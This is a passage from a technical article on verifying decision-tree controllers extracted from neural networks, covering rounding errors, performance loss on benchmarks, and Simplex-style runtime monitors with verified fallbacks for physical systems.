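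The other approach starts from a controller that is already correct. Formal synthesis tools divide the state space into a grid and use the equations of motion to calculate which actions are safe in each cell. The result is a table with a proof, but the table can have millions of rows. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) compresses such tables into trees. Most tree-learning methods allow some errors on their training data, but dtControl keeps splitting until the tree gives a permitted action for every row, so the proof also holds for the tree.

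If the table permits several actions in a cell, dtControl can keep whichever one makes the tree smallest. For a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them, this reduced a table of 26,244 rows to a tree with three tests. The tree uses only two of the ten temperatures, so the building needs only two sensors. Other tables shrink much less. One for an aircraft had 2.1 million rows, and its smallest tree still had more than 400,000 leaves.

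For a small system with known equations, these methods are probably worth trying before extraction because they have fewer steps that can go wrong. Extraction makes more sense when a good network already exists or when the state space is too large for a grid or a search.

### From the verified tree to the program

A tree is easy to turn into code because each test becomes an if-statement. dtControl generates the C code automatically, with lines such as `if (x[1] <= 20.625)`. Most of the difficulties come from timing, input preparation and the way computers store numbers.

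**Execution time.** A tree makes at most as many comparisons as its depth, so the 177-node quadrotor tree needs at most ten. An ordinary feedforward network also performs a fixed number of operations, but usually many more. Timing matters to the proof because Schilling and colleagues' model assumes that the tree produces its action instantly. If the real program takes 5 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond period, the old action continues for a quarter of the period. The team should either include that delay in the model or show that it is too short to matter. The measured delay has to include everything between the sensor and the motor, since the tree may be the fastest part.

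**Input preprocessing.** The tree often receives processed values instead of raw measurements. Bastani and colleagues' Atari tree uses the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software extracts from the screen image. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees use 50 hand-designed features. An error in preprocessing can make a correct tree choose the wrong action, so the team has to include this step in the proof or verify it separately. Schilling and colleagues show how to include it for a two-link pendulum whose controller receives sines and cosines of the angles. The verifier converts each set of states to these inputs, splits the result using the tree's tests, and converts the pieces back to states. Where it can't reverse the conversion, it assumes that every state in the set could lead to any of the actions found, which is safe but less precise.

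**Rounding.** A proof usually treats thresholds as exact numbers, but a computer can't store most decimal fractions exactly. In single precision (32-bit), 0.1 becomes approximately 0.1000000015. Suppose a tree tests whether x is at most 0.1, and x arrives in double precision (64-bit) as 0.100000001. The test fails in the proof because x is above 0.1, but it passes in the program because x is below the stored threshold. The machine then performs an action that the proof didn't cover for that state.

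If x were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would happen about once in 670 million decisions, or once every five months of continuous running at 50 decisions a second. The reverse mismatch can be far more frequent. If the sensor value is in single precision and the threshold in double, a reading of exactly 0.1 becomes 0.1000000015 and fails the test it should pass. A sensor that reports in steps of 0.1 would cause this every time it read 0.1.

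Whether the wrong branch does harm depends on how much safety margin the proof leaves. In the example of the machine on a line, the tree turns back at 5 and the machine never reaches 6. If rounding raised the stored threshold slightly, the machine could overshoot 6 by the same tiny amount. This is harmless if the wall is at 10, but if the wall is at exactly 6, the program could hit it even though the original proof is still correct.

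Verification tools also round numbers. König and colleagues compared pruned and unpruned versions of the same tree, which should behave identically, and found small differences in the number of verified steps. They traced these differences to rounding near the tree's tests.

A team has several remedies, and can combine them:

- Verify the stored numbers. After choosing the number format, read the thresholds back from the program and use their exact values in the proof. Inputs and thresholds should have the same format.
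- Choose thresholds that the computer can store exactly. The 20.625 in the heating controller is one, because it equals 165/8 and binary formats represent eighths exactly.
- Use whole numbers. If the sensor delivers an integer count, the program can compare it with an integer threshold, with no rounding at all.
- Verify both branches near each threshold. For any input within a small distance of the threshold, the proof assumes that the program might take either one. This makes the sets larger and the proof harder, but it doesn't depend on the details of the compiler.

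The team should then test the compiled program at each threshold. The result of a comparison changes only once as the input rises, so the threshold and the next larger number the format can store are enough to check it. For both cases, the team has to set the other inputs so that the program reaches that comparison. The quadrotor tree has 88 comparisons, so it would need 176 test cases.

If leaves contain formulas, the proof must also account for rounding, because every multiplication and addition can introduce an error. This is usually done by calculating the largest possible total error and including it in the proof as a disturbance. In an ensemble, rounding can also change which action has the highest total when two totals are nearly equal, so the order of the additions can affect the result.

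### What the proof still assumes

Even a proof about the exact program that ships depends on a model of the machine. Schilling and colleagues model a cart with fixed masses on a frictionless track. A real cart has friction, and its mass varies with manufacturing and load, so a product needs a proof that covers a range of values. The model may also be wrong in ways that no range would cover. Ashok and colleagues compressed a formally synthesized cruise controller into a tree small enough to read, and noticed that it slowed the car down when the car in front was far away. They might have missed this in the original table, which had almost 300,000 rows. The proof was correct, but the model didn't describe the behaviour its designers had intended.

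The proofs described here also assume perfect sensors. A team can allow for sensor error the same way as rounding error, by verifying both branches within some distance of each threshold, but the distance has to be much larger. An angle sensor accurate to 0.001 radians, for example, has an error more than 600,000 times the rounding error in the example above. A proof that allows for realistic sensor errors can therefore cover most rounding errors with little extra work.

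Finally, the proof covers only runs that begin in its **start set**. The quadrotor proof assumes the drone starts at rest, within 0.05 units of the planned position in two directions and exactly on it in the third, so it doesn't cover a controller that restarts mid-flight after a power failure. The team has to list every situation in which the controller might take over, including restarts and handovers from a human operator, and either include each one in the start set or prevent it.

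### What to repeat after a change

A team that retrains the network needs a new tree and a new proof before the product can benefit. The new tree can look very different even if the network has changed only slightly, because a different first test changes the data that all later tests are fitted to. A newly extracted tree would also lack any manual repairs, such as the safety test that Bastani and colleagues added to their Pong tree.

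Other changes require less work:

| What changes | Tree | Proof | Tests of the compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network, but the old tree stays in the product | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The network, and the product should benefit | Extract again | Repeat | Repeat |
| A threshold or action in the tree | Edit | Repeat | Repeat |
| The machine, its sensors or the range of starts | Keep if the proof succeeds | Repeat | Keep if the code is the same |
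| The control period | Keep if the proof succeeds | Repeat | Repeat the timing tests |
| The compiler, processor or number format | Keep | Repeat if the stored thresholds or the delay change | Repeat |

Repeating the proof for each new tree may take only minutes of computing time, but the schedule should allow for initial failure. None of the 36 trees that König and colleagues fed into VESPA passed verification over the full horizon at the first attempt.

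## Measuring the performance given up

A proof that a tree is safe doesn't show how well it does its job. A team that wants to ship the tree also has to know how much performance the product would lose without the network. The direct way to measure this is to run the machine with each controller and compare the results, mainly the return (the total reward over a run) and the number of runs in which the task fails.

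### A fair comparison

Both controllers should face the same episodes. The team stores the random seeds that fix the starting states and disturbances, and runs each controller once with every seed. Suppose the network fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes and the tree in 18. If they ran on different episodes, the difference of 0.8 percentage points has a 95 per cent margin of about ±1.0, so it may be chance. If they ran on the same episodes, the team can compare their results on each one. If the tree failed in the same 10 as the network and in eight more, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1 per cent of the time.

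An average score can hide rare failures. A cart-pole controller that drops the pole immediately in one run out of 100 and is otherwise perfect still averages about 495 out of 500, so the team should report the worst runs and the failure count along with the average. If the team sees no failures in n independent runs, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 10 per cent for 30 runs and 0.3 per cent for 1,000.

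The final comparison also needs episodes that weren't used to choose the tree. König and colleagues picked their six high-scoring cart-pole controllers from 53 candidates by average score over 30 episodes. This favours candidates that were lucky in those 30, so the chosen controllers' scores are probably a little too high. König and colleagues ran the six again over 1,000 episodes.

A team also considering the network with a fallback should test it on the same seeds, because whether it outperforms the verified tree or program depends on how often the fallback takes over.

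### Why fidelity is a poor substitute

Fidelity is easier to report, because it needs only a list of states and no closed-loop runs, but it gives every disagreement the same weight. For example, a cart might cross 100 sections of track and choose in each whether to go fast, which takes one second, or slow, which takes two. Section 50 is a sharp bend where a fast cart leaves the track. A run scores 200 minus the travel time in seconds, or zero if the cart leaves the track.

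| Controller | Goes slow in | Agreement with the network | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Section 50 | – | Arrives after 101 s | 99 |
| Tree A | No section | 99% | Leaves the track | 0 |
| Tree B | Sections 40 to 60 | 80% | Arrives after 121 s | 79 |

Tree A has much higher fidelity than Tree B but fails in every run. Tree B is a usable controller, though it brakes too early and speeds up too late.

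Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, use an equation that counts each disagreement at its true cost. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

tree's return = network's return + the sum of A(s, a) over the tree's own run

where a is the tree's action in state s. A(s, a), called the advantage, is the change in return if the machine takes action a in state s and then leaves everything to the network, compared with leaving everything to the network from the start. Each of Tree B's 20 needless slow sections has an advantage of −1, which gives 99 − 20 = 79. Tree A makes one mistake with an advantage of −99. The tree should therefore be fitted to the advantages, and VIPER's weights are a step in that direction. They depend only on the worst action in each state, however, whereas Li and colleagues score every action.

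### How much trees lose on benchmarks

The most useful recent comparison is in *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026). They trained networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and extracted trees from them with VIPER. The trees had a maximum depth of six, so at most 127 nodes. The first five rows below are their averages over three training runs, and the last two are single results from Bastani and colleagues.

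| Task | Tree size | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Depth up to 6 | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | Depth up to 6 | −98.6 | −97.1 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | Depth up to 6 | −62.6 | −67.8 |
| Lunar lander | Depth up to 6 | 283 | 164 |
| DoorKey (fetching a key and opening a door) | Depth up to 6 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
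| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The trees show no measurable loss on cart-pole and mountain car, and a small one on acrobot. The losses on lunar lander and DoorKey are large, though they may partly reflect the limit on depth. The size of a typical loss on lunar lander is very uncertain, because only three trees were trained and their scores had a standard deviation of 54 points. The 95 per cent interval for the average tree's score extends from about 30 to 300. However, a team that ships one particular tree can measure its loss as precisely as it likes by running more episodes.

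Continuous actions require larger trees. The half-cheetah tree scored only 4 per cent below the network, but it needed almost 10,000 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues didn't try to verify it. Hu and colleagues tested four other tasks with continuous actions, but their PPO networks did badly on most of them, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance is lost in extraction. In one task, where a four-legged robot walks to a random goal, the extracted tree scored higher than its network, 329 to 174. A tree that matches a weak network may still be a weak controller, so it helps to compare both with a conventional controller.

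In Pong, only the network played from the screen. The tree received extracted positions and speeds, so the result doesn't show that a tree can work from images. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees had low fidelity on raw observations, which suggests that large inputs can be a problem for trees even without images.

### Where the loss comes from

An ordinary tree applies one fixed action throughout each leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth control law in steps. For example, Zhu and colleagues extracted the pendulum program −12.05·η − 5.87·ω, where η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. If both range from −0.5 to 0.5, such a tree needs at least 283 leaves to stay within 0.5 of the program's output everywhere. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number, because each input that affects the action doubles it. This is probably one reason the half-cheetah tree was so large.

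Some networks also have a memory of earlier inputs. A tree that receives only the current measurements can't reproduce their decisions, however large it is.

**Imitation error.** Li and colleagues quote a bound on the loss when a tree fitted only to the network's runs drifts into unfamiliar states. If the tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of the states that the network visits, and can lose at most one point per step, it loses at most T²·ε points over T steps. The bound grows with T² because the tree has T chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. For 500 steps and 1 per cent disagreement, the bound is 2,500 points, although only 500 are available. VIPER's repeated rounds of training are meant to reduce this loss.

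A team can often tell these two causes apart by comparing the tree's outputs with the network's on the tree's training data. If the outputs differ even there, the tree is probably too small or lacks the right inputs. If they match there but the tree does badly when it controls the machine, the data probably lack the states that matter.

**Cutting a soft program down to a discrete one.** Some methods train the program directly by gradient descent, without a network to imitate. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so these methods begin with a soft program. Every test gives a probability instead of a yes or no, and the action comes from a weighted mixture of many possible programs. After training, the method keeps the most likely program and turns its tests into sharp thresholds. Hu and colleagues measured the effect on an earlier method of this kind, π-PRL:

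| Task | Soft program | After the cut | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pushing an object to a target | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Further training repaired the damage on DoorKey and the pushing task but not on the other two. Hu and colleagues explain the drop with a formula for the change in return:

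change = m·(Q_keep − Q_del) / (1 − γ), averaged over the states that the discrete program visits

Here m is the share of the mixture that the cut deletes, Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of the kept and deleted parts, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If the cut deletes 30 per cent of the mixture, the deleted part was worth 0.1 points more than the rest, and γ is 0.99, the program loses three points. Further training may not recover this loss, because the cut can leave the program with too few branches to express a good policy.

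Hu and colleagues' method, DiPRL, makes m small before any branches are deleted. During training it penalizes the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread over the possible programs. They prove that m can't exceed this entropy, so little remains to delete once the entropy is near zero. Their formula covers only the loss from deleting branches, and turning soft tests into sharp ones can cause a further loss. In the maze, DiPRL's program also scored well below π-PRL's soft program, so the penalty itself may have lowered performance.

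A sales document or paper may report the soft program's score because the training software displays it, but the score that matters is that of the discrete program that ships. The maze result shows how misleading the soft program's score could be.

### Ways to recover performance

**Training the tree to maximize its own return** avoids the limits of imitation. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a tree with PPO and keeps its tests strictly yes-or-no throughout, so no later conversion can reduce its performance. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL earned significantly more reward than other tree-learning methods on several tasks, especially lunar lander and a pendulum with continuous force. The tree is no harder to verify, since the verifier receives the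 same kind of tree. However, it may still perform worse than a network because its form is restricted.

Direct training doesn't always beat extraction. DiPRL's programs scored 260 on lunar lander and 0.95 on DoorKey, far above the VIPER trees, but the VIPER trees did better on acrobot and mountain car. DiPRL's programs can also test a weighted sum of all the inputs, while an ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the training method.

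**Weighted sums in the tests** can make a program very short. Hu and colleagues found one for cart-pole with a single test:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity
   − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular velocity > 0:  push left
else:                                       push right
```

It scores the full 500, but its boundary runs diagonally through the state space. This complicates verification if the verifier stores sets of states as boxes. An ordinary test splits a box into two smaller boxes, but a diagonal cut leaves pieces that aren't boxes, so the verifier has to enclose them in larger boxes or use a more complicated shape.

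Larger trees can follow the network more closely, but they take longer to verify. In Pong, raising VIPER's score from 20 to 21 took a tree about six times as large. Bastani and colleagues needed 36 to 40 seconds per state to check the robustness of a 7,967-node tree, but under 3 seconds for a 769-node tree with the same score. Closed-loop proofs can slow down even more, because every additional test may split the sets of states again at each step.

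Li and colleagues found that fitting a tree to advantages also takes more nodes than plain imitation does on the same data, and that the method works poorly when the tree must stay small. They therefore added a penalty for disagreeing with the network, so the objective again partly rewards fidelity.

**Formulas in the leaves** remove the steps. One leaf with the pendulum formula replaces the 283 constant leaves, and Bastani and colleagues needed only two leaves with linear formulas to stabilize cart-pole. But the verifier then has to track how the action varies with the state inside each leaf. Boxes do this poorly because they record each quantity's range but not how the quantities vary together. König and colleagues also support zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that, for linear motion, preserve these relationships exactly. However, a zonotope cut by one of the tree's tests is generally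 no longer a zonotope, so each cut adds some error. Formulas are therefore most attractive when they leave the tree with very few tests.

Retraining a tree to pass verification can raise or lower its performance. In König and colleagues' experiments, the average cart-pole score fell, but the median was still 492 out of 500, so a minority of trees accounted for most of the loss. They suspect their training setup caused the drop, because it ended practice runs at 200 steps although scored runs can last 500. On mountain car, the average score rose from 84 to 92.

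### Replacing networks in video streaming and traffic scheduling

Some engineers prefer a tree or program for reasons unrelated to proofs. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, a tool that converts neural controllers for computer networks into trees. One of these controllers, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality for each few-second segment of an internet video. Another, AuTO, sets priorities and routes for data flows between servers.

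The Pensieve tree had 200 leaves and lost less than 0.6 per cent of the network's quality score. The AuTO tree lost no more than 2 per cent. Both losses are much smaller than the networks' gains over older methods, which were 14 per cent for Pensieve and up to 48 per cent for AuTO.

The trees also ran much faster. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds per decision, and many short flows finished before it could act. The tree was 26.8 times faster, so it could schedule 33 per cent more flows on one set of traffic data. With this wider coverage, average completion times improved by 1.5 and 4.4 per cent on the two data sets, compared with the original system. The system therefore performed better overall even though the tree's individual decisions were slightly worse than the network's. This can happen wherever the network is too slow for the job, but a simulation that pauses while the controller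 computes would not show it.

The benefit of replacing Pensieve's network with a tree was a smaller web page. The network added about 9.4 seconds to the page's loading time on a typical connection, and the tree added 0.06 seconds.

The tree's readability helped the engineers find a fault it had copied from the network, Pensieve, which almost never chose two of its six quality levels, even on a connection where one of them was ideal. The engineers added more examples of those two levels to the tree's training data and fitted it again. The new tree scored about 1 per cent higher than the network on average. Converting a network to a tree took less than 40 seconds, whereas retraining the network could have taken hours or days.

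Nobody formally verified these trees, and *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* treats verification as a separate problem that other tools could address. The evidence comes from test installations, including a 16-server network and a prototype on a programmable network card, rather than from a commercial service.

Google has put a short, readable program into service to help Borg, its scheduling software, assign work to computers in its data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system that produced it, in which language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the best ones become the basis for new proposals. By May 2025 the program had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of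 deployment as the operational advantages of readable code.

The search wrote code from the start and had no network to imitate, so this is a case of shipping a program but not of extracting one. The 0.7 per cent is a gain in computing resources and doesn't show how a neural scheduler would have performed. VentureBeat reports that Google evaluated the rule in a simulator built on historical workloads. The announcement mentions no formal proof of the rule, although it says that a circuit change proposed by the same system had to be verified as functionally correct. A poor scheduling decision wastes computing time, so tests and close monitoring may well be enough for a scheduler. Neither case is a precedent for relying on a verified surrogate in a safety-critical product.

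### When worse performance means less safety

In a scheduler, lost performance costs money. In a product that brakes, steers or warns, it can also cause injuries, even if the tree satisfies the property the team proved.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If the network brakes 25 metres before an obstacle, the car stops just in time. If the tree brakes 0.2 seconds later, the car travels another 4 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour. This could happen even if the controllers disagree on only a few decisions in an hour of driving. Requiring a proof that the car always stops in time would rule this tree out, but requiring a weaker proof, for example that the tree always brakes once an obstacle is within 21 metres, would not.

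Needless alarms are harder to rule out with a safety proof than missed dangers, because a warning system that sounds constantly never misses a danger. Suppose a real danger arises once in 10,000 hours. If the network gives a false alarm every 1,000 hours, about one alarm in 11 is genuine. If the tree gives one every 100 hours, only about one in 101 is genuine, and people who hear that many false alarms are likely to react more slowly or switch the system off. Needless braking can also cause a collision with the vehicle behind, a risk left out of a model that contains only the car and the obstacle.

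A single return can hide such changes, because a tree may gain enough points for comfort or speed to offset a few late warnings. The team should therefore count missed, late and needless interventions separately for both controllers, and decide before the comparison how large an increase in each it would accept.

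## Keeping the network with a verified fallback

A team that can't accept the tree's losses can ship the network and add a monitor that checks each action before it reaches the machine. When the monitor can't confirm that an action is safe, a verified fallback chooses the action instead. The safety proof then covers the monitor and the fallback, so the network can be as complicated as the team likes.

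Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running.

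Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a team can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from changing any item, and checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the result is always correct.

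The system can check whether a controller's command would leave the machine in a state from which the fallback can still keep it safe, though there is often no way to check whether the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Sha presents both as conventional control software, so the 777 is a precedent for the architecture but not for using it with a neural network.

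### The algorithm and its proof

The design needs a fallback T and an invariant set I for that fallback. I must contain every start state and no unsafe state. From any state in I, and under any disturbance in W, the fallback's action must lead to another state in I. At every control step, the software does the following:

1. Measure the state x and compute the network's action a.
2. Compute the set R of all states that the machine could be in one step later, R = { f(x, a, w) : w in W }, or a larger set that contains them.
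3. If all of R lies in I, apply a. Otherwise, apply the fallback's action T(x).

The safety proof is by induction. Every run starts in I. Suppose the machine is in I at step t. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the next state is in I because the monitor has checked every possible next state. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback keeps the machine in I. The machine is therefore in I at every step and never reaches an unsafe state.

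The proof assumes nothing about the network, so a team can retrain the network without repeating the proof. It does assume that the model f and the disturbance range W are correct, that the measurement of x is accurate, and that the monitor finishes its calculation on time. Like other discrete-time proofs, it also needs a margin for what happens between steps.

In the line-and-wall example, where the tree keeps the machine in [0, 6) and the network doesn't, the monitor changes the run from 2.03 as follows:

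```
network alone:         2.03  3.03  4.03  5.03  6.03  7.03 ... (wall)
network with monitor:  2.03  3.03  4.03  5.03  4.03  5.03 ...
```

At x = 5.03 the network outputs +1, which leads to 6.03. This is outside [0, 6), so the monitor applies the tree's −1 instead. The run is safe but identical to the tree's own run. The combined system can do better than the fallback tree only where the network's action differs from the tree's and the monitor accepts it.

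How often that happens depends on the invariant set. The same tree also keeps the machine in [0, 10), because it moves the machine from positions below 5 to positions below 6, and from positions in [5, 10) to positions in [4, 9). With this larger set, the monitor accepts the move to 6.03 and the three after it, and intervenes only when the next move would reach 10.03. The machine then alternates between 8.03 and 9.03. Both sets keep the machine safe with the same fallback, but the larger one gives the network far more freedom. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the largest such set the fallback's recoverable region.

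### Using the verified tree as the fallback

The fallback in this example is the verified tree, so a team can ship both the network and the tree.

The fallback may have to take over at any moment and stay in control indefinitely, so the monitor needs a proof that supplies an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves while the tree is in control. Bastani and colleagues proved that a cart-pole tree is safe for ten steps, but their proof doesn't supply such a set. The unlimited-time proof by Schilling and colleagues does, but that set doesn't limit the cart's position.

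Zhu and colleagues build the program and its invariant set together. They search for a polynomial E that is positive at every unsafe state, is at most zero at every start state, and never increases from one step to the next under the program. The states where E is at most zero form an invariant set. At run time, the monitor only has to predict the next state and evaluate E there.

If no single formula works for all start states, the algorithm shrinks the region around one start state until it finds a formula it can verify. It then picks a start state that the resulting invariant set doesn't cover and repeats. A pendulum that may lean no more than 23 degrees needed three formulas, each with its own invariant set.

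### How often the fallback intervened

Zhu and colleagues tested the combined system on 15 simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the program never intervened. In the other eight, the network alone failed in between 8 and 371 of the 1,000 runs, and the program prevented all of these failures. The results for five of the eight were:

| Task | Failed runs, network alone | Interventions | Share of decisions | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, network with fallback | Steps to settle, program alone |
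|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 0.001% | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 0.04% | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 0.005% | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 0.02% | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The network with the fallback settled into a steady state faster than the program alone in all 15 tasks. This is good evidence for keeping the network when the alternative is a short program made of linear formulas. A large tree might have come closer to the network's speed. Zhu and colleagues don't report how quickly the unmonitored network settled, so the table doesn't show how much the interventions slowed it.

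The absence of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation followed the same model as the proof and a correct implementation was very unlikely to fail. A real machine that behaves differently from the model would be a harder test.

The published algorithm also predicts only one next state, which isn't enough when there are disturbances. Suppose a disturbance shifts every move on the line by up to 0.1 in either direction. The tree then keeps the machine in [0, 6.1). At 5.03, the network's action has a predicted next position of 6.03, which is inside the set, but the disturbance could carry the machine to 6.13, which is outside it. A monitor that checks the whole range from 5.93 to 6.13 would reject the action.

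The intervention rates should be treated as rough, too. Zhu and colleagues report 236 interventions for the self-driving task in their main results, but 128,851 in a separate experiment. Both used polynomials of degree four, and they don't explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues also show how a team can keep an old network when conditions change. After they made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the network alone failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. They produced a new verified program in under ten minutes, and it prevented the failures with about nine interventions per run. Training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The time saved would matter more for a network that takes days to train.

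### Shields, retraining and run-time proofs

**Shielding** is a closely related method that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2018. As Phan and colleagues summarize it, a tool takes a formal safety rule and a model of the system and generates a shield, which monitors the learned controller and corrects its unsafe actions. The method needs finitely many states and actions, so a team has to divide a continuous system into a grid first. Zhu and colleagues also call their verified program a shield, but it works on continuous states directly. Other methods find the safe action closest to the network's output instead of switching to a second controller, and this usually interferes with the network less.

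**Neural Simplex**, a method by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network after an intervention and retrains it. In the original Simplex design, a rejected controller stays disabled until someone turns it back on. In Neural Simplex, the network keeps proposing actions while the fallback is in control, but the software only simulates their effects. Training heavily penalizes actions that the monitor would reject.

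Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that drives to a target through 12 obstacles. They ran the initial and retrained networks on their own from the same 1,000 starting states. Runs in which the network proposed an action the monitor would have rejected fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The safety proof still holds after retraining, but a product team's earlier performance measurements apply only to the old network.

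**Black-box Simplex** removes the need for a verified fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that for nonlinear systems there is no direct method of constructing a trusted fallback and monitor. Their system verifies a complete plan at every step instead:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of commands to follow it, ending in one that the machine can safely repeat forever, such as staying parked.
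3. The monitor checks the whole plan by simulation, or by computing reachable sets if there are disturbances.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and applies its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the plan stored earlier.

If the machine begins with a safe plan and the monitor and its model are correct, the stored plan is always safe, by the same kind of induction as before. The machine therefore stays safe even if the network and the fallback are both wrong.

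Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-box Simplex with simulated F-16 aircraft flying toward the centre of a circle. Their fallback used neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The required minimum separation was 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when those networks were used alone, while Black-box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the closest distance under Black-box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

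This approach requires more computation in flight. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft within the two-second control period, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster code or more processors. It would also have to allow for wind and other disturbances, which requires computing reachable sets instead of single simulations. Mehmood and colleagues computed such sets for seven simple robots in about two milliseconds, but they consider the calculation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

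Recent work seeks a compromise between proofs prepared in advance and proofs made at run time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that precomputed switching formulas take very little computation to evaluate but become overly cautious when the sets they are based on are too restrictive. It proposes choosing among several fallbacks and constructing their safe regions at run time from data identified during design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also favours real-time reachability for switching decisions, within a fixed limit on computation.

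### When the tree alone performs better

A team can make a first estimate of whether the combined system is worth building. Suppose the network alone scores 100, the verified tree scores 94, and a cautious fallback that mostly brakes scores 70. If the fallback is in control for a share q of the time, the combined system scores about

100·(1 − q) + 70·q = 100 − 30q

This equals the tree's 94 when q is 0.2. If the fallback is in control for more than a fifth of the time, the tree alone is better. In general, the break-even point is

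q = (network's score − tree's score) / (network's score − fallback's score)

If the tree scored 99, the break-even point would be only about 3 per cent. If the tree is the fallback, the estimate becomes 100 − 6q, which never falls below the tree's own score. A team that already has a suitable verified tree should therefore consider using it as the fallback before designing a more cautious one.

The share q depends on how long interventions last as well as how many there are. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, each intervention replaced a single action. The rover's fallback, by contrast, brakes to a standstill, turns to a safe heading and drives until it is well clear of obstacles. Phan and colleagues recorded a takeover in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs the fallback was in control for an average of 156 steps, or almost 16 seconds. If a typical run lasted about 140 steps, as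 in their other tests, q was roughly 5 per cent. With the scores above, the combined system would get about 98.5.

The formula gives only a first estimate, and it is too optimistic because switching changes which states the machine visits. When the rover's network regains control, the rover may be somewhere the network would never have taken it, and the network may do badly there. The fallback's score of 70 also comes from complete runs, but in the combined system the fallback takes over mainly in difficult situations.

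The error can also go the other way. On the line, with [0, 10) as the invariant set, the tree eventually makes every second decision. If the score were the machine's average position, the tree alone would score about 4.5 and the combined system about 8.5. The tree's interventions lower the score only a little because the machine is already far to the right when they occur. A team that has built the combined system should therefore measure its score directly.

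The estimate also leaves out the computer needed to run both the network and the monitor at every step. Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, give this as a reason to prefer a stand-alone controller in embedded and real-time systems. They extract a tree from the network and then synthesize a controller that always obeys a given rule but otherwise follows the tree as closely as possible. For example, their simulated taxi had to visit a gas station at regular intervals, a rule the network had not been trained to follow.

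### What can go wrong, and how to prevent it

An error in the monitor can let a dangerous action reach the machine, so the team has to verify the monitor's code as rigorously as the fallback's and protect both from the network's software. Sha requires that faults in the unverified part can't corrupt the verified part, and that the verified part always runs on time. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one can't take down the other through a shared operating system, and using a default plan if a controller produces no output. The ASTM F3269 standard covers designs of this kind for aircraft.

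Even a correctly coded monitor can have a wrong model of the machine. A worn brake or a heavier load changes how the machine moves, so the monitor may accept an action that takes the machine out of the invariant set. The team can widen the disturbance range W to cover expected differences. The monitor can also compare each prediction with the state it measures one step later. If the measured state is outside the predicted set, an assumption has failed and the monitor should take control away from the network.

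Handing over to the fallback may not be enough at that point, because the fallback's proof usually depends on the same model. If physical failures are likely, the team needs a fallback whose proof covers the damaged machine, or a way to shut down that doesn't depend on the model.

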